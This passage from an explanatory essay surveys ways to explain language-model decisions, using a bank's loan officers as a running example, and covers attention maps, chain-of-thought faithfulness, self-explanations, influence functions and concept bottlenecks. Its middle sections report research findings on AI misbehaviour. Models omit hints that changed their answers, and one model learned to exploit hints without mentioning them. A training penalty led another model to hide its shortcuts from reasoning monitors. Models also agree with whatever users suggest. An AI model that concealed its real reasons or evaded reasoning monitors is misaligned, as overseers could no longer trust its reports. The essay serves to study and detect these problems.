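$$\text{accuracy}=q\,r+(1-q)(1-w)$$

where q is the share of the model's answers that are correct, r is how often people follow a correct answer, and w is how often they follow a wrong one. In the table, the figures for r and w are invented, but they change in the directions that Kim and colleagues found.

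| What people see | Follow a correct answer | Follow a wrong answer | Correct decisions out of 100, model right 80 times | Correct decisions out of 100, model right 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 85% | 60% | 76 | 62.5 |
| Answer and explanation | 95% | 80% | 80 | 57.5 |
| Answer and sources | 90% | 40% | 84 | 75 |

With the more accurate model, the explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 76 to 80, although people now follow four-fifths of the model's mistakes. The model alone would also have scored 80, so the people add nothing to its accuracy. People and the model together do better than the model alone only when the people have sources. With the less accurate model, the explanation reduces the number of correct decisions. A study that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make the same explanation look good or bad, depending on how many wrong answers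 the researchers included.

The programme had found that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. The apparent contradiction with Kim and colleagues is probably due to what the explanations contain. A heat map in the wrong place exposes a fault in the system, while a language model's written explanation usually adds details that support its answer, even when the answer is false. The programme's finding still held in the experiment when the fault was visible. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, 3 contained statements that could not all be true, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none.

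These contradictions are an unreliable protection against over-reliance, because three-quarters of the wrong answers came with explanations without them, and better models may contradict themselves less often when they are wrong. Kim and colleagues also mention a smaller fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, with 16 people per group, which likewise found that explanations increased over-reliance and that contradictions reduced it.

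Sources help only if people look at them, and a model can cite pages that don't support its answer or don't exist. According to Kim and colleagues, participants in an earlier experiment with AI search rarely clicked on the links.

Researchers who study language model answers have paid less attention to highlighting. The experiments that Kim and colleagues cite highlighted the parts of an answer that the model was uncertain about, and found that some ways of showing uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately while others do not. This highlighting marks words in the answer to show readers where to be careful, whereas an attention map marks words in the prompt to show where the model drew information from. The experiments therefore don't show that an attention map would have the same effect.

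### Planning a test of an attention map

A bank testing its own map needs enough of the model's mistakes to measure over-reliance. If the model is right 95% of the time, a sample of 40 applications will contain about two wrong recommendations. The bank would need nearly 400 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group, or 40 officers who each see ten, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 50%. It would need more than that because decisions by the same officer are not independent.

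The bank will therefore have to include more mistakes than officers meet in their normal work. Davis and colleagues, citing work by Yin and colleagues, note that people's trust depends partly on the examples they see, so officers who keep finding errors will become more cautious than they would be at their desks. The bank can limit this by mixing in many correct recommendations and not telling officers how many are wrong. It should then report separately how often officers followed correct and wrong recommendations, and use the model's real accuracy in the formula above to estimate the overall effect.

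The officers should see the full application, as they would in practice. If they see only the shaded lines, the test measures how well the map works as a summary. The bank should also record how long each decision takes and repeat the test after some weeks of use, when officers may have learned to read the map better or stopped looking at it.

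## Choosing another kind of explanation for a language model

If attention maps don't help the bank's loan officers make better decisions, the bank can try another kind of explanation. Besides heat maps, the DARPA teams built systems that justified their answers in words, showed examples, used models a person can read, or took advice from the user. Each of these has a counterpart for language models (methods such as LIME, for example, use model induction), but the evidence for them is very uneven.

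### Justifications in words

The Berkeley team had to train additional networks to explain its systems' decisions. A language model can write the explanation itself, either after it answers or as reasoning beforehand. Only reasoning written before the answer can influence it, and one can test whether it did by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

Many researchers already treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that use such reasoning. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers make central claims that depend on the reasoning accurately describing what the model did. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

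Barez and colleagues set four conditions for calling written reasoning faithful. Each step has to matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer has to result from the written reasoning and not from something it hides. The text has to include every critical cause, and the logic has to be sound. The soundness condition is odd because, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, an accurate account of a model that reasons badly would contain bad reasoning. A loan officer looking for the model's mistakes needs only the other three conditions.

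They describe three ways written reasoning can fail, each requiring a different test. Sometimes the model reasons backwards from an answer it already has. In one case, a model was given a trigonometry problem and told that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal features showed that it had chosen an intermediate value to produce that result. Someone without access to the model's internals can detect this by running the prompt with and without the hint.

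Models also correct mistakes without saying so. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, in the next step. A careful reader can find such an error, and the answer may still be right. The third failure leaves no trace in the text, so only tests inside the model can reveal it. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that work like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60, but when asked for its method, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

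### How often models mention a hint

Most figures for the faithfulness of written reasoning come from the first of these tests. Researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, select the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

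In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A simpler keyword count found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the final answers may omit it simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

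The exact rates depend on how cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test in three small models and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the models had been using the reasoning. They also had the models write many versions of their reasoning. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 versions mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or a pattern of black squares, writing more versions barely raised the chance of a mention.

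This is a good argument against treating the hint test as a complete measure of faithfulness, but it does little to help users, who normally read one version. If each version has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, but someone who reads a single version will still miss it nine times out of ten.

Written reasoning is probably most informative when the model needs it to answer well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. It also cites a study that found models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The bank should therefore trust written reasoning more for a long affordability calculation than for a yes-or-no judgement that the model could make immediately.

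### Whether self-explanations help predict a model's behaviour

A more favourable result comes from a test close to DARPA's measure of mental models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted what the first would answer for a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

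$$\text{gain}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

Here a is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raised a from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 30%, because a would have risen by 9 of the 30 percentage points available. The gain from the 18 models' explanations ranged from 11% to 37%. It also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

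Much of this benefit doesn't depend on the explanation coming from the model it explains. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from reasons another model could supply from the question and the answer. The remaining benefit was small but appeared in all five families, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about its criteria that another model's explanations lack.

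Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, killing the men. The bank can run the same kind of check by changing one detail of a refused application and seeing whether the model's stated reason still predicts its decision.

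The main study used models rather than people as predictors, covered only classification, and gave the models no obvious incentive to hide their reasons. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers have no correct explanations of a model to train it on, so they use substitutes. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used leave-one-out scores to find the most influential word in each text and trained the model to name that word. They counted an explanation as faithful if hiding the named word changed the answer.

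Training raised the share of faithful explanations from 12% to 30% for a 7-billion-parameter model that classified the sentiment of tweets. A share of 30% is probably near the limit, because hiding the most influential word changed the answer in only about 34% of a sample of the training texts. Training the model to name words also made it better at rewriting a text to change its own answer. But on news topics, the same model got worse at naming the word (from 25% to 20%).

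*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* describes training on longer explanations. The researchers calculated saliency scores for a model's answer and for each of five explanations, then trained the model to prefer the explanation whose scores ranked the question's words most similarly to the answer's scores. Agreement improved without any loss of accuracy, and the improvement carried over to other datasets, but not from LIME to integrated gradients or the reverse. The models may therefore have learned to score well on one measure without explaining themselves better. An explanation can also draw on the right words but make a false claim about them.

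In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models to mention when a hint had influenced their answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers that new hints pointed to. Afterwards, 6% of responses exploited a hint without mentioning it, compared with 88% for models without the earlier training. That training made the use of hints visible but did not stop the models from learning to exploit them.

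### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

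Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Solution features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. If shortcuts increased by as much, the number that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

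Almost two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning after the penalty, so it was still worth reading. But anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. A bank that fine-tunes its own model should likewise not reward explanations for looking acceptable to its compliance staff.

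### Examples and training data

For their explanations of collapsed lungs, the Rutgers team used Bayesian teaching, which chooses examples by modelling a learner. The method favours a set of examples D in proportion to how strongly it would lead the learner to the system's own conclusion h:

$$P(\text{show } D\mid h)\propto P(\text{learner concludes } h\mid D)$$

Suppose a loan officer can't tell whether the model refuses people for low income or for missed payments. It would help a lot to see an applicant with a low income and no missed payments whom the model approved, and one with a high income and missed payments whom it refused. The bank can produce such examples by running the model on more applications, without access to its weights. The examples show how the model behaved in those cases, but not what caused the behaviour.

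Research on language models has mostly pursued a different use of examples, which is to trace an output to the training texts that contributed to it. The standard method, influence functions, estimates how the output would change if one passage z had counted slightly more in training:

$$\text{influence}(z)\approx\nabla_\theta F^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p(z)$$

F is the log-probability of the answer, and θ is the model's weights. The last factor is the direction in which training on z changes the weights. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists such changes, and the first factor measures whether the change makes the answer more likely. For a model with a single weight, if the first factor is 2, H is 10 and the last factor is 3, the influence is 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6. If H were ten times larger, the influence would be 0.06.

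For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every passage, and computing these for the whole training set takes about as much work as training on it once. Storing each gradient would take 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the Hessian and saved computation partly by using keyword matching to shortlist training passages, which could miss a passage that makes the same point in other words. They also found that a passage's influence nearly vanished when its key phrases were in reverse order.

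Retraining the model without the passages and comparing the outputs would test the result directly, but this is too expensive for any large model. Outsiders also often lack access to the training data, because few developers publish it. Young's study includes two models with published training data, the OLMo models from the research institute AI2. Even a perfect trace could not show whether the model was right to refuse this applicant. It could show where the model learned to associate missed payments with refusal, but loan officers seldom ask about that.

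### Models built around named concepts

The University of Texas at Dallas team started from models that people can read. The closest equivalent for language models is a concept bottleneck, a layer in which each number stands for a named concept and through which information has to pass on its way to the output. In the simplest design, the output is a weighted sum of the concepts:

$$\text{logit}=\sum_k w_k c_k$$

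Suppose a model flags complaints about fraud when the logit is above zero. It gives the concept "unauthorized payment" a weight of 2.0, "stolen identity" 1.5 and "question about fees" −1.0. A complaint that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on these concepts gets a logit of 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6, so the model flags it. If an employee sees that the customer did authorize the payment and sets the first concept to zero, the logit falls to −0.2 and the model no longer flags the complaint.

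The sum is an exact account of the last step, but the network that scores the concepts is as opaque as any other. It might score "unauthorized payment" highly because the complaint is angry. To test for this, the bank would have to compare the concept scores with labels that people have given the same complaints.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that classifiers built around a layer of named concepts were competitive with ordinary ones in accuracy, and sometimes better. Generating text this way is harder, because the concepts would have to capture everything that could affect any next word. Developers can preserve quality by adding a channel for information that has no named concept, but the more information passes through it, the less the named concepts explain. As far as their developers have disclosed, the leading general-purpose models of late 2026 are not built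 around such a layer.

Another compromise is to keep the language model but use ordinary software for the final calculation. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. Anyone who can read the program can see how the answer follows from it. A bank could calculate affordability this way. However, the model might still translate the application wrongly, and no program can decide whether a customer's letter sounds credible.

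### Advice from the user

The written advice in the Berkeley team's driving studies is the easiest of the programme's ideas to apply to language models, because people already give these models instructions and correct them in conversation. For example, a loan officer can write "ignore missed payments that the customer has since paid" and run the application again.

Advice is easy to give, but its main weakness is that models may follow bad advice as readily as good. Young cites a study in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers that the user suggested. If the model changes its decision after an officer objects, that may only show that it tends to agree with people.

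The model's explanation also doesn't reliably mention the advice it used. In Young's tests, when hints that exploit this tendency changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged them 53.9% of the time. Young also cites work on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An officer therefore can't tell from the explanation whether the model used good advice.

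It is better to compare decisions made with and without the instruction, using some applications it should affect and some it shouldn't. The bank should also give the model some wrong advice to see whether it follows it. A correction normally lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt, so a rule meant for every loan has to go into the standing instructions.

### Matching the explanation to the question

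Sun concludes that no single form of explanation is sufficient for all tasks, so the table starts from the user's question. Users can combine several of the methods, for example by deleting the passage a self-explanation cites and checking whether the decision changes.

| User's question | Kind of explanation | Access needed | Test it should pass | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the model draw information from at this step? | Attention map | Attention weights | Removing the highlighted words changes the output more than removing random ones, on the same model and task | Dark words may have little effect on the output |
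| Which passage did the answer depend on? | Deletion scores, such as leave-one-out or ContextCite | Output probabilities, or many repeated answers | The scores predict the effects of new deletions | Repeated information gets scores near zero |
| Why this answer and not another? | Contrastive saliency scores | Output probabilities or weights | Removing high-scoring words shifts the choice between the two | The explanation depends on the alternative chosen |
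| What would the model do in a similar case? | Self-explanation, or examples of its decisions | Text output | People predict new decisions better with it than without it | A convincing reason that the model doesn't apply consistently |
| How did the model work through a long problem? | Written reasoning | The full reasoning, not a summary | Changing a step changes the answer, and the text mentions planted hints | The real cause is missing from the text |
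| Where did the model learn this? | Influential training passages | Weights and training data | Retraining without the passages changes the output | Cost, and passages that researchers never shortlisted |
| Which concepts decided the output? | Concept-based model | A model built for the purpose | Concept scores match human labels, and changing one has the stated effect | A concept's name doesn't match what it measures |
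| How do I correct an error? | Advice or instructions | The prompt | Decisions improve on new cases, and the model resists wrong advice | The model agrees with whatever the user suggests |
| When can I trust the model? | Measured error rates for each type of case | Ability to run the model on cases with known answers | The rates hold on new cases | Real cases differ from those tested |
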